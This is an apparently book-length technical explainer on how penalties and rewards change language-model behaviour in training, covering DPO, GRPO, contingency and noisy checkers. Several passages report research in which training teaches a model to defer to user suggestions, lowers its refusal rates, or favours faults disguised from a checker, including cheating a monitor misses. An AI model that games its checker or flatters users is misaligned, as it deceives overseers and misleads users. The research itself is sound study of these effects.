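When the update step is small, an unpenalised token i gains probability only if pᵢ + pₖ, where k is the penalised token, is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 here. B and C together have 0.4, so B loses probability when C is penalised. If the most likely token is penalised, every other token gains, because the sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability. If the most likely token has 95 percent and a rare token is penalised, only the most likely token gains.

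Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proved two parts of this for steps of any size: the penalised token always loses probability, and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. They call the concentration of probability on the most likely token the squeezing effect. The effect is weaker when several continuations are about equally likely, and *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves that penalising one of them moves most of its lost probability to the others.

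Comparing responses within a group doesn't remove the effect. Suppose a group of ten samples has six As, three Bs and one C, and C gets a reward of −1 while the others get 0. After subtracting the mean, each A and B has an advantage of +0.1 and C has −0.9. Adding these up changes the model's scores for A, B and C by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.9, the same as before. B still becomes less likely, even though all three of its samples had a positive advantage.

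### Learning from fixed pairs

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. It starts from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty is proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), where π₀ is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

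r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

The prompt's term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore put this expression into the formula that reward models use for the probability of a preference, and train the policy itself to predict people's choices. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

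L = −log σ(m), with m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]

where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). Reducing this loss moves the parameters along

β(1 − σ(m)) × [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

This is a policy gradient for a group of two responses with equal and opposite advantages. With β = 0.1, every token of the preferred response starts with an advantage of +0.05 and every token of the rejected one with −0.05. Both advantages move toward zero as the margin m grows.

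Although each update treats a response's tokens alike, the trained model contains separate credit for each one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the log-ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens, so each token has an implicit reward of

β log [π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

If training cuts the probability of "1899" from 0.2 to 0.05, the word's implicit reward is 0.1 × log 0.25, or about −0.14. A word whose probability hasn't changed gets 0. Rafailov and colleagues prove that a model that fits the preferences perfectly assigns each token its optimal advantage under some reward function consistent with those preferences.

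They illustrated this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained to summarise Reddit posts. One summary described an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level job. When they changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position, the model's implicit rewards changed at the altered words and stayed about the same elsewhere. The example is encouraging, but they didn't measure how often this works. It also concerns credit read from the model after training. That credit presumably emerged as misplaced credit cancelled out over many pairs.

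### When the preferred response also loses

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. If the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 10 from its reference value and that of the rejected one by 50, the margin with β = 0.1 is 4. The loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the preferred response is now about 22,000 times less likely than before.

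Training can lower the probability of the preferred response, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs. Some of the fall is unavoidable. Rafailov and colleagues show that any change from the reference model lowers the policy's log-ratio, averaged over responses drawn from that model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, which makes those responses typical of it, so their probability should be expected to fall. But the argument doesn't limit how far it falls or determine which responses gain probability instead.

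Razin and colleagues studied the replacement in a simple setting. They used prompts asking a model whether it agreed with a statement, fine-tuned the model to give the preferred one-word answer, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the average over ten runs, each on a different prompt, at the point where the preferred answer's probability had fallen furthest.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
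|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "No" with a leading space |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other spellings of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other spellings of "sure" |

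When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability went to harmless variants of the preferred one. When they meant nearly the same thing, much of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

The softmax update alone would always raise the preferred answer's probability. Both answers are alternatives for the same token, so their effects on all the other scores cancel, while the preferred answer's score rises and the rejected one's falls by the same amount. The preferred answer's probability can still fall because tokens share parameters. A model computes each raw score by comparing its internal state with a vector for that token, and DPO shifts that state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

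In a simplified example, each answer is a vector of two numbers, one for negation and one for informality: "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1). This removes the negation that the two answers share, and the result has a larger dot product with "Yes" (1.5) than with "No" (0.5). The update also raises "No" directly, but this may not be enough to offset the difference.

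The same thing happened with full responses in a safety experiment. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred over other responses. For more than 70 percent of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs was meant to make the models refuse more often, but Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, with similar drops on test prompts.

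When both responses in a pair are refusals, they are similar, like "No" and "Never", so penalising one also penalises most of what makes the other a refusal. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses differed most, as measured from the model's internal states, refusal rates rose. Adding a term that rewarded imitation of the preferred responses also prevented refusal rates from falling, but raised them less. The problem also occurred when training used only pairs of two non-refusals, so it isn't specific to refusals.

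### Rejected text from another model

The two responses in a longer pair soon diverge. Their tokens and contexts are identical up to the first difference, so the push up on the preferred response and the push down on the rejected one cancel exactly over that stretch. After it, the model predicts the two texts from different contexts, and the pushes cancel only partially. The penalty on the rejected text can then shift probability towards the tokens that were already most likely in that text's context.

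Ren and Sutherland looked for this squeezing in Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. During DPO they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and random strings of words, and almost all fell. To find where the probability had gone, they took the most likely token at each position of the preferred response. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than ordinary fine-tuning raised that of the preferred responses. A sequence of the most likely tokens isn't necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the squeezing may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after this kind of training.

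The effect of a penalty depends on who wrote the rejected response. UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, contains answers that several different models gave to the same prompts. Many of their tokens are very unlikely under the policy in training, and penalties on unlikely tokens squeeze the most. A token with a probability of 0.1 percent has its score pushed down by 0.999 times the step on every pass through the data. If the policy writes its own responses, it produces that token about once in a thousand tries, so the average push is a thousand times smaller, and it shrinks further as the token becomes rarer. With a fixed pair, the push weakens only as the margin grows. A log-probability has no lower limit, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, notes that pushing one down lacks the convergence guarantees of ordinary training.

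As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before running DPO, so that the rejected text was no longer unlikely. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned in the usual way, winning 47 percent of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 percent with ChatGPT as judge and 60 percent with Claude.

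Using the model's own responses isn't enough to prevent displacement. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models generated the refusals themselves, and those runs failed badly. When they trained the same models on human-labelled responses from a variety of other models, the preferred responses gained probability and refusals didn't drop. The similarity between the two responses in each pair mattered more there than who had written them. The models' own responses also came from the current policy only at the start of training, because DPO kept using the same pairs as the policy changed.

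### Training on penalties alone

After these failures, it is surprising that a model can improve from penalties alone. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems, sampling eight fresh responses per problem and checking the answers with a program. One version gave wrong responses −1 and left correct ones out of the update. Another used only correct responses. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once in 1 or 256 attempts.

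| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Penalties, with rewards at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

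AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 3.3 points is one problem. The MATH results are more reliable. There, training with penalties alone improved single-attempt accuracy almost as much as GRPO and PPO did, without the loss at 256 attempts that came with reinforcing correct answers. Rewarding a correct answer concentrates probability on it and takes probability away from other correct answers. The model trained on penalties kept nearly all of its original variety.

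This is the same softmax arithmetic that produces squeezing, applied to different tokens. A wrong answer sampled from the current policy consists mostly of tokens to which the policy gives high probability. Penalising the most likely token raises the probability of every alternative, as in the first row of the three-token table. Penalising a rare wrong token does squeeze probability towards the most likely one, but the policy seldom samples rare tokens. Training also penalises a mistake only while the policy still makes it.

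Probability taken from a wrong answer also had a good chance of reaching a right one, because the untrained model could already solve 96.9 percent of the MATH problems within 256 attempts. Zhu and colleagues describe the process as refining what the model already knows. They tested mainly Qwen models, which are strong at maths. *Nautile-370M* (2026) reports that a much smaller model instead got worse under standard GRPO, because the gradient from its many wrong answers overwhelmed the gradient from its few right ones. Scaling the gradient from wrong answers down to the size of the gradient from right ones turned the decline into a gain of 2.4 points on grade-school problems.

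Even for a strong model, penalties alone work only for a while. Zhu and colleagues saw performance fall after hundreds of updates, but not when they kept rewards at one-tenth weight. It's also unclear how far the result extends to RLHF. A program that checks answers marks each one right or wrong regardless of the others, but with a reward model, even a decent answer gets a penalty if the rest of its group is better. Making decent answers less likely is less clearly helpful than making wrong ones less likely.

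### Correct steps in wrong answers

GRPO samples fresh responses, but it can still hold down the probability of correct ones. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this on maths questions. For each question, they sampled eight responses, made one GRPO update and measured how the probability of the correct responses changed, then restored the original model. For many questions the correct responses barely became more likely, and for some they became less likely. When the update ignored wrong responses, the gains in probability were often several times larger.

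The worst cases involved wrong responses that were nearly right. One question asked how many odd primes there are below 30. A wrong response listed the primes correctly and described the right method, but left 29 out of its list of odd numbers and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in the response. The penalties that most harmed the correct responses were on words like "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belonged to sound reasoning. If the responses had opened identically, the penalties on these steps would have largely cancelled against the rewards for the same steps in the group's correct responses, but the openings were worded differently.

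When Deng and colleagues reduced the penalty on the tokens their analysis marked as harmful, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model over five benchmarks rose from 41.1 to 41.9 percent. Most of that gain is one extra AIME problem, but the change also helped in the other four comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.4 points. Removing all penalties lowered the average to 39.8 percent, so the wrong responses still contained useful information. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that a model learns more from near misses than from random wrong answers. Near misses are also the answers whose correct parts most need protection.

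*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. According to its theorem, wrong responses do more damage when they are similar to the correct ones, as in Razin and colleagues' pairs, or when they have a low probability under the policy, as in Ren and Sutherland's. GRPO's clipping limits how far a penalty can lower a token's probability, but *Rewards as Labels* (2026) points out that the clipping doesn't cap the penalty on a token that has become more likely. If a token in a wrong response has become three times as likely since the policy sampled it, it gets three times the penalty, and a few such tokens can dominate the group's update.

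Two papers from 2026 disagree somewhat about which tokens in a wrong answer to penalise. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* recommends penalising positions where the model was uncertain, since this can cut off a wrong line of reasoning, and argues that penalties at confident positions mostly add noise. *TTPO*, a method that penalises responses whose answers differ from the majority's, leaves half the tokens unpenalised and concentrates on unlikely tokens at positions where the model was confident. Penalising such a token moves probability to the model's most likely token. This uses the squeezing effect deliberately, and it helps only if the most likely token is right.

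Correct answers that the policy didn't sample can lose probability as well. Suppose the policy solves a problem by a common correct method 70 percent of the time and by a rare correct method 10 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. A group of eight samples contains six uses of the common method, two failures and no use of the rare one. Because the advantages add up to zero, the rare method's score doesn't change, but the common method's score rises. After one update with a step size of 1, averaged over the group and without dividing by the standard deviation, the probability of the common method rises to 76 percent, while failures fall to 15 percent and the rare method to 9 percent. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that training can raise the total probability of correct answers in this way while concentrating it on the ones already sampled.

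Giving penalties more weight than rewards eases the problem. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) proves that this raises the score of every unsampled response, and describes this effect as an incentive to explore. A higher score doesn't guarantee a higher probability, as the example of token B showed. With rewards at one-tenth weight, the rare method in this example would still become less likely, but it would end at 9.5 percent instead of 9.

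## How reliably a penalty follows an output, and how fast the output declines

A penalty lowers an output's probability only if other outputs receive it less often. Suppose a reward model takes a point off nine in ten answers that give the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower, but also off nine in ten that give the right year. Both kinds of answer then have the same average advantage, and the policy goes on giving the wrong year as often as before. The speed of correction depends on the difference between two probabilities, called the contingency of the penalty:

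Δ = P(penalty | output) − P(penalty | other output)

The output can be a whole response or any feature of one, such as a wrong year. If the reward model penalises 60 percent of answers with the wrong year, and 10 percent of the others for being blunt, Δ is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Δ is 1 when the reward model penalises every answer with the wrong year and no others, and negative when it penalises the others more often.

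The measure comes from the study of instrumental learning, in which an animal or person learns to act for a reward. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard definition of the measure, ΔP, which is the probability of an outcome after an action minus its probability without the action. Experimenters can lower ΔP by also giving rewards when the action has not occurred. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a 1-in-20 chance of receiving a food pellet in each second whether or not they pressed a lever, so pressing gained them nothing. In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency*, mice pressed a lever less over eight days after food began to arrive at random times, though they still went to collect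 the food.

### From contingency to speed

The simplest model of a fault has two outcomes. The policy produces the fault with probability p and a faultless alternative with probability 1 − p, and a single parameter, the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), controls the choice. A penalty subtracts c from the score. The expected reward is then

J = −c [p × P(penalty | fault) + (1 − p) × P(penalty | no fault)] = constant − cΔp

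A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the gradient of J with respect to the log-odds is −cΔp(1 − p). With a learning rate of η, each update changes the two quantities, on average, by

log-odds: −ηcΔ p(1 − p)

probability: −ηcΔ [p(1 − p)]²

The factor p(1 − p) appears twice for different reasons. One comes from the probability that exactly one of two random responses contains the fault, which is 2p(1 − p). A comparison between them is informative about the fault only in that case. The other converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability. Lowering the log-odds by 0.1 reduces a fault's frequency by about 2.5 percentage points if it appears in 50 percent of responses, but by only 0.1 of a point if it appears in 1 percent.

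Adding up these small steps gives the time the fault takes to fall from one probability to another. In units of 1/(ηcΔ), it is F(start) − F(end), where

F(p) = 2 log(p/(1 − p)) + p/(1 − p) − (1 − p)/p

| Fall in the fault's probability | Time with the policy gradient | Time when reweighting by exponentiated reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.1 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 to 0.01 | 95 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 905 | 2.3 |

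With ηc = 0.1 and Δ = 0.8, one unit of time is 12.5 updates. The policy gradient takes about 170 updates to reduce the fault rate from 50 to 10 percent, 1,200 more to reach 1 percent, and another 11,300 to reach 0.1 percent. Halving Δ doubles all three figures. If Δ is zero, the policy learns nothing on average, no matter how large the penalty is.

The formula is symmetrical around 50 percent, where correction is fastest, so a fault that appears in nearly every response is as slow to correct as a rare one. Reducing a fault from 99 percent of responses to 90 percent takes 95 units, because the policy seldom writes the fault-free responses that training would have to reinforce.

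A heavier penalty can make up for weak contingency on average, because the speed of the decline depends on the product cΔ, but it also magnifies the noise. For example, a fault might appear in 50 percent of answers, with the baseline equal to the average score. If the penalty follows 90 percent of faulty answers and 10 percent of the others, Δ is 0.8, and the average update reaches twice its standard error after two or three samples. If the figures are 55 and 45 percent, Δ is 0.1, and the same precision takes about 400 samples. Making the penalty eight times heavier restores the average speed, but that precision still takes about 400 samples.

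Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a similar law for GRPO. They describe a checker by Youden's index, the share of correct answers it rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If withholding the reward counts as the penalty, this index equals Δ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks as a fault becomes rare, so the later stages go faster. With a perfect checker and very large groups, the three stages in the table take about 5/η, 14/η and 43/η.

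The last column of the table describes an update without this slowdown. It multiplies each output's probability by the exponential of η times its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Rad and colleagues derive this rule by maximising the expected advantage minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The fault's log-odds fall by the same amount, ηcΔ, at every update, whether it appears in half the responses or one in a thousand. But the rule needs the average reward of every output, including those the policy almost never produces. An algorithm could approximate it by giving extra weight to the few samples in which a rare fault appears, but this would make the updates much noisier.

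### What a KL penalty leaves behind

Without a KL penalty, any positive contingency would eventually eliminate the fault in this model. With one, some of the fault remains even after unlimited training. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL penalty is proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). When penalties are random, the average reward takes the place of r, which is −c × P(penalty | fault) for the fault and −c × P(penalty | no fault) for the alternative. Dividing one probability by the other gives

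final odds = reference odds × exp(−cΔ/β)

Suppose the reference model gives the wrong year 20 percent of the time and the penalty is five times β.

| Contingency Δ | Wrong year at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% |
| 0 | 20% |
| −0.2 | 40% |

The fault remains 12 times as common with a contingency of 0.5 as with a contingency of 1. Developers can compensate with a larger c or a smaller β, but a smaller β also lets the policy move further from the reference model in every other respect.

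A run may stop long before it reaches this optimum. Even without the opposing KL penalty, the policy gradient would take about 600 units of time to reduce the fault from 20 to 0.17 percent. Rad and colleagues put the final balance at a different point, because in their equations the push from the reward weakens faster than the pull of the KL penalty as the fault becomes rare. They agree, however, that the fault ends below its reference level if Δ is positive, at that level if Δ is zero, and above it if Δ is negative.

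### When outputs share parameters

The two-outcome model's largest omission is generalisation between outputs. It gives each fault its own parameter, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a penalty on a wrong date in one answer can change the dates in thousands of others. This can make correction much faster than the formula predicts. If a training set has 10,000 prompts and each batch uses 100 of them, a parameter that affected only one prompt would change in one batch out of 100, while a parameter behind the same fault on all the prompts would change in every batch. Sharing parameters can also hinder correction, as it did when a penalty on one refusal made other refusals less likely.

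Most prompts also have more than two possible outputs. Rad and colleagues extend their model to K correct ways of answering and M wrong ones, each with its own score. If the ways within each set are equally likely, the total probability of a wrong answer falls at a rate proportional to 1/K + 1/M. With ten of each, it falls a tenth as fast as with one of each, because the policy learns about only one of them from each sample. The model also predicts that training evens out the probabilities of the wrong answers, which slows the decline further, while the correct answer that was most likely at the start comes to dominate the other correct ones.

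Harmless text also has a contingency. In the earlier example, half of the answers include a paragraph of history, and only those answers can give the wrong year. The contingency is 1 for the wrong year and 0.4 for the paragraph, since 40 percent of answers with the paragraph get the penalty and none of the others do. If one parameter controls whether the policy includes the history and another controls which year it gives there, the log-odds of the paragraph start falling at 0.10ηc per update and those of the wrong year at 0.12ηc. The policy therefore learns to avoid the history almost as fast as it learns the correct date.

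### Traits that accompany reward

A theorem from evolutionary biology covers all such cases, however many outputs there are and however they share parameters. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives it for language models, treating each prompt-response pair as a member of the population.

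Let s be a score for some trait of a response, such as 1 if it contains a history paragraph and 0 if it does not, and let T be the average of s over the policy's responses. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor ω, its new probability divided by its old one. The new average is the old policy's average of ωs. The average of ω itself is 1, because probabilities add up to one before and after the update. The change in the trait is therefore

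ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω] E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The trait becomes more common if the responses that gained probability tended to have it, whether or not it affected their scores. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" when the reward doesn't target the trait. The equation needs a second term, E[ωΔs], if the update changes the trait score s of a given text. This can happen when s measures the model's internal activity as it processes the text, but not when s depends only on the words.

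For a small step of the exponentiated update, ω is approximately 1 plus η times the difference between a response's reward and the average reward, so the change in the trait is η times the covariance between reward and trait. In the special case where the only reward is a penalty of c and the trait is either present or absent, that covariance is −cΔp(1 − p), where Δ is the contingency. With the policy gradient, ω also depends on which parameters the responses share, so two responses with the same reward can gain different amounts of probability.

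Soubki and colleagues first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action. They gave some actions a trait that had no effect on reward but was correlated with quality, either positively or negatively. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

Soubki and colleagues then tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question had four options and, except in control runs, came with a suggestion from a user, such as "Another person suggested D." The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Every run had 100 updates, and each update used eight responses to each of 16 new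 questions. They repeated each condition three times.

The influence of suggestions was measured by asking the model 512 fixed questions twice, with a different wrong suggestion each time, and comparing how often it chose a particular wrong option when the user had and hadn't suggested it. If a model can only guess, the value of following a suggestion depends on how often suggestions are right.

| Suggestion correct | Chance of reward if the guess follows it | Chance of reward if the guess doesn't | Difference (points) | Followed wrong suggestions after training |
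|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | −20 | effect near zero |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | effect near zero |
| 50% | 50% | 17% | +33 | almost always |
| 75% | 75% | 8% | +67 | almost always |
| 90% | 90% | 3% | +87 | almost always |

The models learned to follow suggestions in exactly the conditions where following one does much better than guessing. Training did not directly reward agreement with the user, and a model that worked out the sums would have earned more reward than one that followed suggestions that were correct half the time. But agreement correlated with reward strongly enough that the policy adopted it within 100 updates.

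The estimates from the Price equation tracked the measured influence closely and ended within 0.033 of it in every condition. Because the equation is an identity, true of any update, the close match mainly confirms that a modest number of samples gives good estimates of the covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them, since it requires ω, which nobody knows until the update has happened. The behaviour of the models is the more important result, although it comes from one small model and one task.

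Soubki and colleagues also applied the equation to a model's internal activity, using a sparse autoencoder to break that activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school maths and tracked 15 features whose initial correlation with reward was positive, negative or near zero. They trained only the layers above the one they measured, so that a given text always produced the same features. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. Most of this change came in the first three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving afterwards. The predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98.

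In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research presented a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers report verifying it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. They are mainly concerned with misaligned traits. Arguments about whether training will encourage these traits have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to give researchers common measurements for comparing and testing those arguments.

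### Errors in the reward

A checker can fail to penalise a fault or raise a false alarm by penalising a good answer. If these errors are random, contingency combines them in one figure:

Δ = 1 − share of faults missed − share of good answers penalised

If a checker misses 30 percent of faults and penalises 20 percent of good answers, Δ is 0.5, and in the two-outcome model training takes twice as long to reduce the fault's frequency as it would with a perfect checker. As long as Δ stays positive, the checker's errors slow the decline but don't reverse it.

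Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Unit tests checked whether each program was correct, and the researchers reversed some of the verdicts at random before rewarding the model. They used GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. They then measured the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved 12.8 percent.

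| Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs not rewarded | Δ | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The theory predicts this order. Accuracy rose throughout training in every run with a positive Δ, more slowly when Δ was smaller, and hardly changed when Δ was zero. The theory also predicts that noisy runs would eventually reach the accuracy of clean ones. The experiment can't confirm this, because the runs stopped while their accuracies were still far apart.

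The collapse at −0.1 was much faster than the simple model can explain, since a contingency of that size should act at most a third as fast as one of 0.3. Rad and colleagues point out that a failing model may write longer programs that exceed the length limit. Their software gave these programs no reward, even when the random reversal would have rewarded them, which would change the effective Δ. Shared parameters may also have contributed, because a single bad habit can break programs for every prompt, whereas writing correct programs takes many separate skills.

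The two runs with a Δ of 0.3 also differed, with missed faults doing more damage than false alarms. Rad and colleagues relate this to their result that errors die out faster in the long run when there are no false alarms, but that result would favour the missed-fault run, which did worse. A better explanation is that about 87 percent of programs were wrong at the start of training. The missed-fault run rewarded 70 percent of these, so most of its rewards were undeserved. The false-alarm run withheld the reward from 70 percent of the few correct programs, so its rewards were rare but always deserved, which made each one highly informative. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also enlarges the updates when rewards are rare. If every problem had the same 12.8 percent success rate, the false-alarm run would start out learning 2.3 times as fast as the missed-fault run with very large groups,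 and about 1.25 times as fast with groups of eight, most of which would contain no reward. Without the division, the two runs would learn equally fast on average.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a stronger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems with three tests each. The reward was the share of tests a program passed. With a chosen probability q, they reversed every test result for every response in a group. This flips the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is 1 − 2q times what it would be without reversals, which corresponds to a Δ of 1 − 2q.

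Towards the end of training, the model trained on clean rewards scored 89.0 percent on 90 new problems. With reversal rates of 5 to 20 percent, scores were within a point of this. They were 1.4 points lower at 25 percent and 2.0 points lower at 30 percent, and they dropped substantially at 40 percent and above. At 30 percent, the average update is 40 percent of its usual size, so the small drop in score probably means the run was long enough to make up for most of the slower learning. The differences are uncertain, since the 95 percent interval at a 20 percent reversal rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

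The same error rate did more harm when the errors fell on individual responses. The table gives final scores for a 10 percent error rate.

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All results for a whole group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All results for one response | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| A single result for one response | 85.2 | 86.4 |

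A group of eight correct programs shows why this might happen. If an error reverses every score in the group, the scores are still equal and the policy doesn't change. If it reverses only one program's score, that program gets an advantage of −2.65 under GRPO, although it is as good as the rest. If each score has a 10 percent chance of being reversed, 57 percent of all-correct groups would contain at least one error. These errors average out, but they add noise, and they make up a growing share of what the policy learns from as it improves. Most of the settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are unreliable.

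In a small check on graduate-level science questions, Plesner and colleagues found that noisy rewards had almost no effect. Qwen3 8B's best score rose from 54.0 percent to 60.0 percent with clean rewards, 60.4 percent with rewards reversed in 5 percent of groups, and 60.3 percent with rewards reversed in 30 percent. Each figure comes from one run, and clean training raised the score by only 6 points, so the experiment could hardly have detected a slowdown.

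### Errors that reverse learning

Random errors reverse learning only if the rates of missed faults and false alarms add up to more than 100 percent, which would make the checker worse than a coin toss. Real checkers rarely do that badly overall, but their errors depend on the content of the response. A checker that performs well overall can still penalize good outputs of a particular kind more often than faulty ones.

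Suppose 70 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 20 percent contain an obvious fault and 10 percent contain the same fault in a disguised form. The checker catches 90 percent of the obvious faults and none of the disguised ones, and it penalises 10 percent of correct answers by mistake. It therefore catches 60 percent of all faults, which gives an overall Δ of 0.5, but the disguised fault has a Δ of −0.1 relative to a correct answer. Under the exponentiated update, the obvious fault quickly disappears, and the disguised one overtakes the correct answers after about 19 units of 1/(ηc). The plain policy gradient takes longer and at first favours the correct answers, because they are more common, but it reaches the same result. With no false alarms, the disguised fault would not overtake the correct answers, but the penalty would provide no incentive to remove it. Hu, Ward and colleagues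 (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalising only detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Plesner and colleagues' experiments with language models as judges suggest how much the source of errors can matter. The judge read each program and predicted which tests it would pass, without running it. The policy's best score was 87.1 percent with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 percent with a 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 90.0 percent with real tests. The untrained model scored 48.7 percent. The smaller judge may simply have made more errors, or it may have made errors that a policy could learn to exploit. One run with each judge can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could a judge's accuracy figure.

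A fault can also become more common under a penalty if it earns reward in some other way. Suppose a confident but false claim raises an answer's score by 0.3, and a penalty of 1 has a contingency of 0.2. The fault gains 0.3 and loses only 0.2 on average, so training reinforces it. Here a larger penalty does change the direction of learning, because at the same contingency any penalty above 1.5 outweighs the gain. Keeping the penalty at 1 and raising its contingency above 0.3 would also work.

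Systematic false alarms are often less harmful, because a correct answer usually has acceptable alternatives. Plesner and colleagues give the example of a maths checker that compares text and rejects 1/e² − 1/6 because its answer key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/(6e²). The policy can learn to write the accepted form. The harm is greater if it never writes that form, because it then gets no reward for solving the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that simple rules often reject valid answers, especially in maths training. It proposes having a small language model recheck rejected answers to estimate how often the rule is wrong, and the training algorithm uses that estimate to correct its updates.

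## Why correction stalls when the sampled responses score alike

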